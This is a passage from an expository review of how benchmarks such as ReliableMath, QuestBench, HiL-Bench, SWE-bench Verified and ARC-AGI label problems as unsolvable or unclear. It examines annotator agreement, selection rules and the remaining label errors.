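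This saves time, and a good reason is easy to check. In the burger example, a reason that gives two possible egg prices, each with a different sandwich price, proves that the text does not determine the answer. But a reason can sound right and be wrong, and an expert who only follows its steps may never look for an answer to the problem. Beck and colleagues' participants missed most of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the task's rules, but they were not mathematicians, so ReliableMath's experts may have done much better.

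The number of bad problems left in the benchmark depends heavily on how many the experts caught. If they never rejected a good problem and caught 80% of the bad ones, there were about 341 bad problems to begin with and 68 remain, or 6% of the benchmark. If they instead caught only half of the bad ones, 273 remain, or 25%.

The rejection rates differ between sources in a way that might be a warning sign:

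| Source | Left after the model check | Accepted by experts | Rejected by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 141 | 132 | 6.4% |
| AMC | 377 | 295 | 21.8% |
| MATH | 449 | 318 | 29.2% |
| Minerva | 408 | 357 | 12.5% |
| **All** | **1,375** | **1,102** | **19.9%** |

The models had removed a similar share of problems from every source (17% to 22%), but the experts rejected far fewer of the AIME problems than of the others. The figures fit two explanations. AIME problems may contain little spare information, so that removing any condition makes them unsolvable. Or the experts may have relied more on the reason DeepSeek-R1 gave when the mathematics was hard, and failed to notice that some problems could still be solved.

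Xue and colleagues could have tested this by giving some experts the problems without the reasons. They could also have mixed in altered problems known to have answers, with false reasons attached, and counted how many the experts accepted. They report neither test, and they don't report how often two experts agreed.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote and checked the problems and was then one of the ten models tested, which may also have affected the scores. The experts could reject problems but not restore those the model check had removed, so the benchmark contains only flaws that DeepSeek-R1 recognised when it had the original answer to compare with. In the test, with a prompt that allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, its reasoning identified 70.8% of the flaws, the most of the ten models. OpenAI's o3-mini identified 25.8%. DeepSeek-R1 may be better at this task, but the comparison would have been fairer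 if another model had selected the problems.

### Rating how hard a flaw is to spot

Experts who accepted a problem also rated how hard its flaw was to spot. They chose 0 for an obvious flaw, such as a problem that contains log x and also states that x = 0. They chose 1 if seeing the flaw took step-by-step reasoning, perhaps several minutes of it. They rated 468 problems 0 and 634 problems 1. (The paper gives the second total as 632, but its own rows add up to 634.)

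Every model tested did worse on the problems rated 1, so the ratings reflect a real difference. But the experts could read the reason before rating the flaw, and a flaw seems more obvious once pointed out.

Peng and colleagues altered a competition problem about N, the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Dividing N by 1,000 gives a quotient Q and a remainder R. Solvers must find Q + R, given that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

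The number is 5694, since 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7. Q + R is therefore 5 + 694 = 699. But 5694 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 699 leaves 6, so the stated condition is false.

A reader can check this explanation in a minute, but a solver without it must first find 5694 and then test a condition that was not needed to reach 699. Most people would probably stop at 699. Timing people who had not seen the explanation would better measure how hard such flaws are to find.

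### Human checks in three other datasets

In *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) had two annotators alter school problems to make them unanswerable. The annotators used eight strategies, such as deleting a fact, replacing a number with a range, or asking about a person who isn't in the problem. The resulting dataset, UMWP, has 2,600 answerable problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones.

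One strategy makes a problem unsolvable by replacing two quantities with their total. In one example, a baker makes 61 pastries and 167 cakes and sells 108 items altogether, and the question is how many cakes are left. The original problem gave separate sales figures for cakes and pastries. With only the total, the number of cakes left could be anything from 59 to 120.

Three volunteers judged each altered problem, and Sun and colleagues kept only those that all three called unanswerable. They do not report how many problems they rejected, so the volunteers' rate of agreement is unknown. The paper's kappa values, which reach 0.891, measure agreement between automatic and human scoring of models' answers, not agreement about solvability.

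About 89% of the unanswerable problems have missing or ambiguous information, an unrelated object or no question. Most of these would count here as needing clarification. The remaining 11% of the problems have unrealistic conditions, such as pencils arranged in −14 rows.

Even a unanimous vote can produce a doubtful label. In another UMWP problem, Molly gets a bike for her thirteenth birthday and rides 3 miles every day until she turns 16. Sun and colleagues list Claude 2's answer of 3,285 miles (3 × 365 × 3) as a failure to recognise an unanswerable problem, under the heading "Misidentifying hidden information". This is probably because a leap day would make the total 3,288, but most teachers would accept 3,285.

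Five other volunteers tried 200 of the UMWP problems and had an average F1 score of 93.16%. F1 combines the share of unanswerable problems that a person catches with the share of their "unanswerable" verdicts that match the label. If half of the 200 were unanswerable and both kinds of error were equally common, the average volunteer would have disagreed with the labels on about 14 problems. Some of these disagreements may be the volunteers' mistakes, and others may be cases like Molly's.

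In *MATHWELL* (Christ, Kropko and Hartvigsen, 2024), teachers rated school problems that a language model had written and nobody had deliberately made unsolvable. They judged whether each problem was solvable, whether the model's answer was correct, and whether the problem was suitable for pupils. "Solvable" meant that a problem could be solved and had one correct answer, so vague problems failed as well as impossible ones.

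The teachers, who had an average of 5.75 years of experience, rated 3,234 problems, averaging 42 seconds on each. Of these, 1,230 had ratings from two or three teachers, who agreed on solvability 84.6% of the time. Christ and colleagues do not report kappa, but it would be about 0.4 to 0.5 if each teacher called 80% to 85% of the problems solvable, which is a guess. That is below the 0.67 for *MacGyver*, even though school mathematics should be less a matter of opinion than household repairs.

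When three teachers checked a problem, Christ and colleagues used the majority's label. When two teachers disagreed, they labelled the problem unsolvable. The two-teacher rule is a sensible way to keep bad problems out of a classroom, but it would be a poor rule for testing whether models recognise unsolvable problems, because one teacher's mistake could get a solvable problem labelled unsolvable.

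Flawed problems can also come from expert mistakes. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid mathematicians and students to write new problems for *SOOHAK*, and kept 99 flawed ones as a separate test. They report that these were submissions rejected during quality control because of contradictions, missing assumptions or non-unique answers, although The Decoder's *Math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* calls them "intentionally flawed".

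During that quality control, language models attempted each submission, and two reviewers compared the models' solutions with the author's. If a model's solution cast doubt on the author's answer, the reviewers asked the author to clarify. Son and colleagues give no agreement figure for the 99 flawed problems. They tested 25 people on other SOOHAK problems but not on these, so there is no human score for comparison.

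Eleven models attempted each problem three times. An answer to a flawed problem counted as correct only if it indicated that the problem had no well-defined answer as written. Refusing without engaging with the mathematics counted as wrong. The table compares these results with those on the benchmark's 340 hardest sound problems.

| Model | Flaws recognised | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
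| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.1% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 18.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

The best model at recognising flaws was among the weakest at solving hard problems. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned harder and was allowed longer outputs, the share of hard problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flaws it recognised at least once fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. The models tested are now old, and none is among the three that later rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems.

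SOOHAK's flaws are more realistic than deliberate ones, because each was a mistake that the problem's author had missed. But Son and colleagues did not test corrected versions of the 99 problems, so a model that missed a flaw may not have understood the mathematics. Other flaws may remain among the problems treated as sound. An outside organisation flagged about 5% of a random sample from the whole collection, though its evaluators had simply misunderstood some of these. A 5% fault rate would mean 17 faulty problems among the 340 hard ones. No model solved 124 of the hard problems, and some of those may be impossible.

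### Labels guaranteed by construction

Ouyang's problems need no human check, because the program that builds them guarantees that each label is correct. The program arranges the prices as a tree, so a single chain of links leads from the root to the price the problem asks for. Each link from the root states a price directly, and every other link is an equation between two prices. The program makes a problem unanswerable by removing one link from the chain that leads to the requested price.

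This separates a group of k prices from the root, with only k − 1 equations relating those prices to each other. A reader can choose any price for the sandwich and use the remaining equations to find matching prices for everything else in the group, so the problem has infinitely many answers. A program can generate any number of such problems and control the length of the chain and the position of the break.

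Ouyang told the models to answer "unknown" if the information was insufficient. On the longest chains, GPT-4o still gave a price for 61% of the unanswerable problems. o3-mini did worst on the shortest chains, where it gave a price for 42%. Ouyang read 20 of these o3-mini errors, and in all of them the model had assumed that a dish costs the same at two restaurants. In one case this led it to price a lasagne at 11 dollars, although the problem gave the price at the other restaurant as 6. The label was right, but the construction guarantees only what follows from the equations, and a reader can still add an assumption that seems natural.

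Programs supplied most of the labels in UnsolvableQA, the dataset by Peng and colleagues, including those for 394 of the 441 unsolvable problems in the test set. A program makes a maze unsolvable by blocking a junction that the routes to the exit share, then searches the whole maze to confirm that no route remains. Other puzzles require a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. A SAT solver, which determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met, checks whether such a path exists.

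The other 47 are altered AIME problems, including the one about 5694. DeepSeek's model planned a contradiction, and a language model wrote a new problem around it. If the checking model did not find the contradiction by itself, it received the plan and judged the problem again. People then verified the test problems.

Gemini 3 Pro recognised at least 90% of the unsolvable problems of every puzzle type, but only 21% of the altered AIME problems. The contradictions in competition mathematics may be harder to find, but wrong labels could also lower the score, because a model that correctly answers a mislabelled problem gets the same zero as one that misses a real flaw. Readers have to trust the manual check of the AIME problems, whereas the search rules out wrong labels for the mazes.

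### What this certainty excludes

A program's label is reliable only if the program applies the same rules as the problem's text. Under the usual rules of the game of 24, the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 have no solution, but if factorials were allowed, (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)! = 24 would be one. Someone therefore still has to check that the two sets of rules match.

Automatic construction can also leave clues. Some of Peng and colleagues' networks are unsolvable because they contain dead ends or separate pieces. A model could learn to look for these features without learning to search for a path, and its score would overstate its ability to judge solvability.

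The bigger limitation is that these methods can handle only certain kinds of problem. Ouyang's method covers chains of simple equations, and exhaustive search needs a complete list of permitted moves. Neither can decide whether a solution is "safe and reasonable" or whether a reader would find a sentence vague. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may not cover the unsolvable problems people meet in practice.

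A program can compute labels for some physical problems, such as Yang and Wang's beams, because engineers know the equations. The *MacGyver* problems have no such equations. A program could label the flat-tyre problem only if someone first listed everything that a rusted pipe, duct tape and a broken wrench can do. If functional fixedness made that person overlook a use, even an exhaustive search would miss it, and the program would label a solvable problem unsolvable.

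## Unclear problems: benchmarks that keep them and audits that remove them

Some benchmark makers remove every problem that readers label "needs clarification", as Tian and colleagues did with 7% of the *MacGyver* problems. Others keep unclear problems, or write them on purpose, to test whether a model notices that something is missing and asks for it.

### QuestBench and the single missing fact

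Every unclear problem in *QuestBench*, the source of the problem about Janet's eggs, lacks exactly one fact. Li and colleagues accept a problem only if it can't be solved as stated but learning one unknown value would determine the answer. The egg problem qualifies, but it would not if Janet had also given away an unspecified number of eggs, because a reader would then need two facts.

This restriction makes grading objective, because a question is right if its answer would make the problem solvable and wrong otherwise. Li and colleagues argue that little is lost, since a problem with several missing facts becomes a problem with one missing fact once a model has asked for the others.

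The school mathematics part had 21 annotators, recruited from five countries. It started from existing problems that other researchers had modified by adding one irrelevant fact to each.

1. An annotator tried to solve the problem. Li and colleagues discarded it if the annotator found it ambiguous or gave an answer different from the stored one.
2. Three annotators each translated the problem into variables and equations, and a program checked that the equations led to the stored answer.
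3. Li and colleagues deleted the irrelevant fact and one value that the answer depended on.
4. Annotators rewrote the text without the deleted facts.

The team that built a benchmark of unclear problems first removed the problems that people had found unclear. This was sensible, because a problem that is unclear by accident may invite several reasonable questions, and nobody can say for certain which one is correct. When the team deletes a number itself, it knows what is missing and which question would recover it.

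The annotators' instructions include some of these accidental cases. In one, Janet pays $500 for the material for a brooch and $800 to a jeweller, then "10% of that" for insurance. Her total is $1,380 if "that" means the jeweller's fee and $1,430 if it means both costs. Other cases are much less convincing. In one, a quiz has 60 questions, and the problem is to work out how many points Aries is sure to get. A rater objected that the number of points per question is not given, although most readers would assume one point each. By that standard, a large share of school mathematics would need clarification. According to the instructions, such decisions are partly subjective, and annotators should rely on their own interpretation.

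The screen made these decisions easier to check than the *MacGyver* ones, because an annotator who ticked "Not sure" had to explain why and write the questions that would clear the problem up. Someone who can't think of a useful question may be stuck, and a blank box would show that, unlike a bare vote for "ambiguous".

Models were much better at choosing the right question from a list than at noticing that they needed to ask one. In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed the incomplete school problems with complete versions and told models to give the answer or reply "not sure".

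| Model | Chose the right question | F1 for "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 36.8% |

A model that replied "not sure" at random to the correct number of problems would get an F1 of 50%. On planning puzzles with blocks, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but these three models replied "not sure" to between 0.7% and 4.6% of them when they had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. All three models are now old, but the gap between the columns still matters for anyone designing such a test, because a list of possible questions hints that something may be missing.

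### CRITIC-math: checking a tenth of the problems

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) removed the list and let models ask in their own words. Its benchmark, CRITIC-math, has 1,311 incomplete test problems made from two collections of competition-style mathematics. Of these, 823 lack a premise and the other 488 lack a question. The full text of one problem without a question is "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute."

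DeepSeek-R1 performed most of the steps. It split each original problem into a goal, premises and background, reassembled the text after a deletion, and explained why the result was incomplete. It then judged its own output and had to describe at least two interpretations of each problem it accepted as incomplete.

Three PhD students, two in computer science and one in mathematics, reviewed only 128 of the 1,311 problems and disagreed with DeepSeek-R1 on five. If the sample is typical, about 50 of the 1,311 are not really incomplete, with a 95% interval from roughly 20 to 115.

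That 4% error rate is far below the 20% of problems that experts rejected from ReliableMath, although DeepSeek-R1 had screened those problems too. Part of the difference is probably real, since a text with no question clearly has no definite answer. But the students also saw the original problem, the stated reason and DeepSeek-R1's verdict before giving their own. In one printed example, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the reader must find the length of a hallway. The original added that the robot crosses the hallway in 90 seconds, which makes it 10 metres long. Students who saw both versions could easily spot the missing sentence.

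Huang and colleagues tested models from early 2025. Given only the problem, the models asked for information on about a quarter of the incomplete problems. They did so on about half when the prompt invited questions. The researchers could read the reasoning of two models. In roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases where these two failed to ask about a missing premise, they had identified the need to ask in their reasoning.

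What counts as asking is also open to dispute. Huang and colleagues asked several models how many 60-centimetre tiles are needed for a living room 6 metres long. They report that only o3-mini asked for the width and that the others made assumptions. Qwen3 did assume a square room and answered 100. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's printed reply, which most people laying a floor would be happy with, explains that the total depends on the width, works out two examples, and ends by asking the user for the width.

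### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear only during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, uses gaps that a worker discovers only after starting a task, whereas a careful reader can find the gaps in the benchmarks described above from the text. Trained specialists inserted three to five gaps into each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks, for a total of 1,131 gaps.

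| Type of gap | Share | Example from a database task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no time limit for "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Select "countries in the Middle East", a group that people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | Report on northern Californian schools, but the schools named are in the south |

The specialists stored each gap's answer where the model could get it only by asking. Each gap had to be realistic, arise naturally from the task and prevent a correct solution. It also had to have one exact resolution that was too specific to guess, absent from all the files and independent of the other gaps. The rule about guessing excludes common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer would fill them in without asking. It would also exclude an objection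 like the one about quiz points.

Each task then went through five or six rounds of review by independent human auditors. Elfeki and colleagues do not report how often the auditors disagreed, but they also tested the gaps by experiment. Reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time without the missing information, and at least one had to succeed close to 90% of the time with it. *MacGyver* has no such check on its "ambiguous" votes. However, the models' failures show only that models can't fill the gap, so the auditors still have to judge whether a competent person could.

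In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task description but not explore the database or its documentation. It asked about only 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% normally. The phrase "quick pit stops", for example, seems clear until someone has to write the query. A person who labels problems by reading only the text of a task could easily miss such gaps for the same reason.

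To score questions, Elfeki and colleagues combine the share of gaps that a model resolves (recall) with the share of its questions that are relevant (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and a model resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If the score counted only resolved gaps, a model could do well by asking about everything.

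The next table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database, complete | Database, must ask | Programming, complete | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
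| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The way questions were answered accounts for some of the drop. Another language model compared each question with the stored gaps and replied "irrelevant question" if it was too broad or matched none of them. A human colleague would probably have been more helpful. In a validation test, this judge accepted 91% of the questions that people considered relevant, so if a model asked one good question about each of four gaps, the judge would accept all four about 69% of the time. That could lower a success rate of 90.7% to about 62%, but not to 39.3%. The models, except Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the database tasks, also left most gaps unresolved. Newer models have replaced all four, so the table shows what this kind of benchmark can reveal, not how well current models ask questions.

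### What makes a real question unclear

In all three of these benchmarks, someone created the gaps on purpose. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) instead studies questions that people asked on the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions. It defines a question as poorly posed if answerers cannot identify a dominant interpretation even after thinking about what the asker probably wants.

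By this definition, the egg problem is not poorly posed, because everyone understands that Janet wants the number of eggs left, even though nobody can work it out. With the forum questions, the answerers usually know plenty but can't tell which part of it the asker needs. One person asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. An answerer explained their training and the use of the title, but the asker wanted to know whether they can prescribe medicines. Another asked why a TI-84, a school calculator, is still "so huge" when a phone can do much more. An answerer took "huge" to mean popular and explained why teachers like it, but the asker meant that it was bulky.

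Seven linguists annotated 500 exchanges, two people to each exchange. An exchange consisted of a question, an answer and the asker's response. Four of the linguists saw only the question and answer, and wrote down the question that the answerer seemed to be addressing. The other three also saw the asker's response, and when it showed that the answer had missed the point, they used it to rewrite the question as the asker had meant it. Most benchmark verifiers have no such evidence because they never hear from anyone who wanted the answer.

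To measure how unclear a question was, Srikanth and colleagues had language models list its possible interpretations, then used another model to match each comment on the forum to the interpretations it addressed. They gave more weight to comments with more upvotes. From the resulting shares p₁, p₂ and so on, they calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if every answer addresses the same interpretation, and 2 bits if the answers divide evenly among four.

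The softmax function, which turns the weighted counts into shares, exaggerates small leads because it depends on the difference between two counts and not on their ratio. If one interpretation has a count of 10 and another has 7, the plain shares are 59% and 41%, but softmax gives 95% and 5%. The entropy falls from 0.98 to 0.28 bits, so a divided question looks almost unanimous. The measure does seem to work at the extremes, since two English speakers who saw only the question and its possible interpretations were more divided over the 50 questions with the highest entropy than over the 50 with the lowest.

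Votes on ambiguity can miss problems that are unclear by this definition, because the definition depends on readers interpreting a problem differently, and each reader may see only one interpretation. The person who explained the calculator's popularity would probably have rated the question clear. Three verifiers could all rate a problem clear while each interpreting it differently. Asking each of them to write down what the problem wants, as the linguists did, would reveal these differences with little extra work.

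Unclear questions can still get useful answers. Askers who responded were more likely to say that an answer had met their need if their question was among those with the highest entropy than if it was among those with the lowest, perhaps because the answers covered more ground or raised something new. A typical human answer addressed 44% of the listed interpretations, while a typical model answer addressed 77% in five sentences or fewer. People were more likely than models to pick one interpretation or check what the asker meant. A benchmark that gives credit only for a clarifying question will fail a model that briefly answers each likely interpretation, even though that answer may have met the asker's need.

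### SWE-bench Verified: removing what one reviewer in three doubted

For benchmarks that measure ability, unclear problems are usually a defect. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software faults. Each task comes from a report about one of 12 open-source projects, and the model must change the code to resolve it. Automatic tests taken from the developers' own fix then check the result, and the model never sees these tests.

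The tests sometimes require things that the report does not mention. In one task, a user points out that the software ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, a model must make the software warn that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words that the developers later agreed on, which no reader could work out from the report.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an audit to remove unclear tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers experienced in Python, the language of all 12 projects in the benchmark. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks.

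Each developer rated how underspecified the report was, from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the report made clear what a successful solution required. OpenAI treated 0 and 1 as minor, and 2 and 3 as severe enough to discard the task. The developers also rated, on a similar scale, whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and could flag any other major problem.

OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings, so one developer could remove a task that the other two considered fine. The company accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the rest. The audit flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for unfair tests, and it removed 68.3% in total. Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

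These percentages depend heavily on the rule for combining the developers' judgements. If the three developers objected independently, each would need to object to only 15% of the reports for 38.3% of the tasks to get at least one objection. The real figure for a single developer is probably higher than 15%, since a truly vague report would draw objections from all three, but it is still below 38.3%.

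The two main faults also overlapped. Their percentages add up to 99.4%, but the audit removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both faults. At least four in five of the underspecified tasks therefore also had unfair tests. That makes sense, because a vague report allows several reasonable fixes and the tests may accept only one.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the audit did not just remove hard tasks. Still, some of the discarded tasks were solvable. If the 500 tasks in Verified are typical of the 31.7% that passed the audit, tasks that passed would account for about 10.5 of the original 16 points. The other 5.5 points would have come from discarded tasks, which means GPT-4o would have solved about 8% of them.

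### The faults that remained

The SWE-bench website describes Verified as tasks that reviewers had confirmed were solvable with the available information. Eighteen months after Verified's release, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of them were not solvable. The company had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they found.

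They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of them.

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the solution. One imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a working fix with a different name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the report did not ask for. In one, the developers had fixed three faults at once. The report describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
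- The other 7 tasks had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not review the other 362. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was almost no room left to measure progress.

All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 audit, in which a single severe rating was enough to remove a task. Three developers had reviewed each task, and none of these 246 reviews reported a severe fault. A strict rule for combining ratings does not help when nobody notices the fault. The report with the three fixes reads well by itself, and its fault appears only when someone compares it closely with the tests. The 2026 review had more people per task, and they knew that a capable model kept failing. Repeated failure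 is a good reason to look harder at a task, but choosing tasks this way meant that nobody checked whether the tests for tasks that models usually pass accept wrong solutions.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the report did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's published release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. A working solution normally proves that a problem is solvable, but here it may prove only that the model had seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

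### Removing, repairing or keeping

The programming tasks in HiL-Bench come from SWE-bench Pro. One of the gaps that Elfeki and colleagues inserted is the missing wording of a required warning about outdated software. OpenAI used almost the same fault, in the SWE-bench task about the "copy" setting, to show why that benchmark needed an audit. A model taking HiL-Bench can ask for the wording, but in SWE-bench it could only guess, so a failure there gave no evidence about its ability to program or its willingness to ask.

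A benchmark can therefore test whether models notice unclear tasks only if someone answers the models' questions, or if the scoring rule at least accepts a reply such as "I need to know the width". Otherwise, it is better to remove the unclear tasks. The doubling of GPT-4o's score shows how badly unclear and unfair tasks can distort a result.

Removing unclear problems also limits what a benchmark can measure. Elfeki and colleagues point out that when instructions are always complete, a model that asks questions when it should can't be distinguished from one that guesses confidently. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by less than five points on the complete database questions, but by 34 points when they have to ask. Real requests are often vague, so the first comparison would be of little use to someone choosing an assistant to handle them.

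Keeping unclear problems has drawbacks too. A model can get full marks on a benchmark made up only of unclear problems by always asking for more information. Huang and colleagues guard against this by including the complete original problems. A small model they trained to ask for information still did so on 13% of the complete problems from the harder of their two sources. People also have to agree that each unclear problem is missing information, so QuestBench and HiL-Bench exclude cases where readers might reasonably disagree. The remaining problems are easier to score but less like the calculator question.

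Some unclear problems can be repaired. Ansari and colleagues repaired faulty physics questions. If a question lacks a convention, a benchmark maker can add it and keep both versions, using the original to test whether models ask for the convention and the repaired one to test whether they can do the physics.

A clear but impossible problem needs only a new label. Shojaee and colleagues could have labelled the impossible River Crossing puzzles "unsolvable" and given credit for answering that the pairs cannot cross. The puzzles would then have tested whether models recognise an impossible problem. The rerun by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues could not test this because it dropped those puzzles.

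The tasks that audits discard could be useful in the same way. OpenAI published its developers' ratings for all the tasks they reviewed, including about 650 flagged as underspecified. The gaps in these tasks arose naturally, and the fixes show how each project's developers settled the missing details. However, models may have memorized the fixes, in which case they could fill in those details without asking for clarification. Unclear requests from private projects would make a better test if benchmark makers kept them.

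## Human solve rates as a measure of solvability and difficulty

In OpenAI's audits, developers gave their opinion of each task. A benchmark maker can instead give a problem to several people and measure the solve rate, which is the share who solve it. The solve rate can show that a problem is solvable and indicate how difficult it is.

Human solve rates work best as a measure when a program can check the answers, as it can for the ARC puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A wrong rule is very unlikely to produce exactly the grid stored as the answer, so a match is good evidence that the solver found the intended rule.

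If two different rules fit a puzzle's examples, the puzzle needs clarification, and a solver who picks the unintended rule gets no credit. The solve rate alone can't distinguish an ambiguous puzzle like this from a hard one. The wrong answers can help tell them apart, because several people who independently draw the same "wrong" grid have probably found a second valid rule.

### The first ARC puzzles and H-ARC

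Two people attempted the original private set of 100 puzzles. They scored 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). One person therefore missed three puzzles and the other missed two different ones, so only one person solved each of these five.

In the H-ARC study, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University assigned ten Mechanical Turk workers to each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that 99% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one worker. Much of this figure could be due to the number of attempts, as with the best-answer result for *MacGyver*. If each worker had a 37% chance of solving a given puzzle, at least one of ten would succeed 99% of the time.

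The other 1%, about four puzzles, are not necessarily unsolvable. Each has a stored answer, and an eleventh worker might have found it.

### How ARC-AGI-2 chose and sorted its puzzles

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested candidates for a harder set of puzzles on 407 members of the public, mostly in San Diego. Up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room. They earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Their occupations and experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles had no clear relationship with how well they did.

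Some puzzles require more than one output grid. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 output grids, about seven per grid, and got 62% right. Any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the failures include cases where people looked briefly and moved on.

A puzzle passed the first screening if at least two people had each solved one or more of its grids within two tries. About a third of the puzzles had several grids, so the two people could have solved different ones without either finishing the puzzle. For the sets used in evaluation, a later check required two independent testers to complete every puzzle.

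Every puzzle in those sets has at least two human solvers, because Chollet and colleagues removed any puzzle that fewer than two people solved. This is often shortened to "humans can solve 100%", which is a result of the selection rule and not the score a typical person would get. In the results for the finished benchmark, people got 66% of the attempted grids right. The success rate was 75% when averaged by puzzle, which weights every puzzle equally, however many people tried it.

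Chollet and colleagues also used the solve rates to sort the puzzles into a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and a private set for competitions. In the original ARC, systems had generally scored higher on the public evaluation puzzles than on the private ones, so public scores were a poor guide to private scores. In the new version, the average human solve rates of the three sets differ by no more than one percentage point.

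One AI system's scores give a rough check on the matching. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports 76.1% on the public set, in Land's own test, and 72.9% on the semi-private set, in the official test. With about 120 puzzles in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 11 points, so these scores are compatible with well-matched sets but cannot rule out a moderate mismatch. Land attributes part of the 3.2-point gap to server failures and to a privacy setting that disabled the model's tools in the official test.

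### ARC-AGI-3 and its stricter test

The next version replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes tests of 414 candidate games with 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed.

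The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level on their first encounter. The developers already knew that each game could be won, because they had recorded winning playthroughs. The foundation used the human tests to find out whether newcomers could work out how to win without being told the rules.

The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts, or about seven per candidate instead of ten. The difference may be because it did not count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts and excluded participants who rushed through the games with little effort. Leaving out people who gave up early makes a game look easier than it was for everyone who opened it.

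Many of the failures that did count were also people giving up. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for a successful one, and staff only asked people to stop after 20 minutes. The payment may have encouraged quitting, because a participant who spent 20 minutes on a hard game could earn five dollars but might have earned ten by switching to two easier ones.

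When a game failed the test, the developers looked for the level where most people dropped out. They watched recordings of those people's play to see whether the level was too difficult or its mechanics were unclear, which the solve rate alone could not show, and could then change the level.

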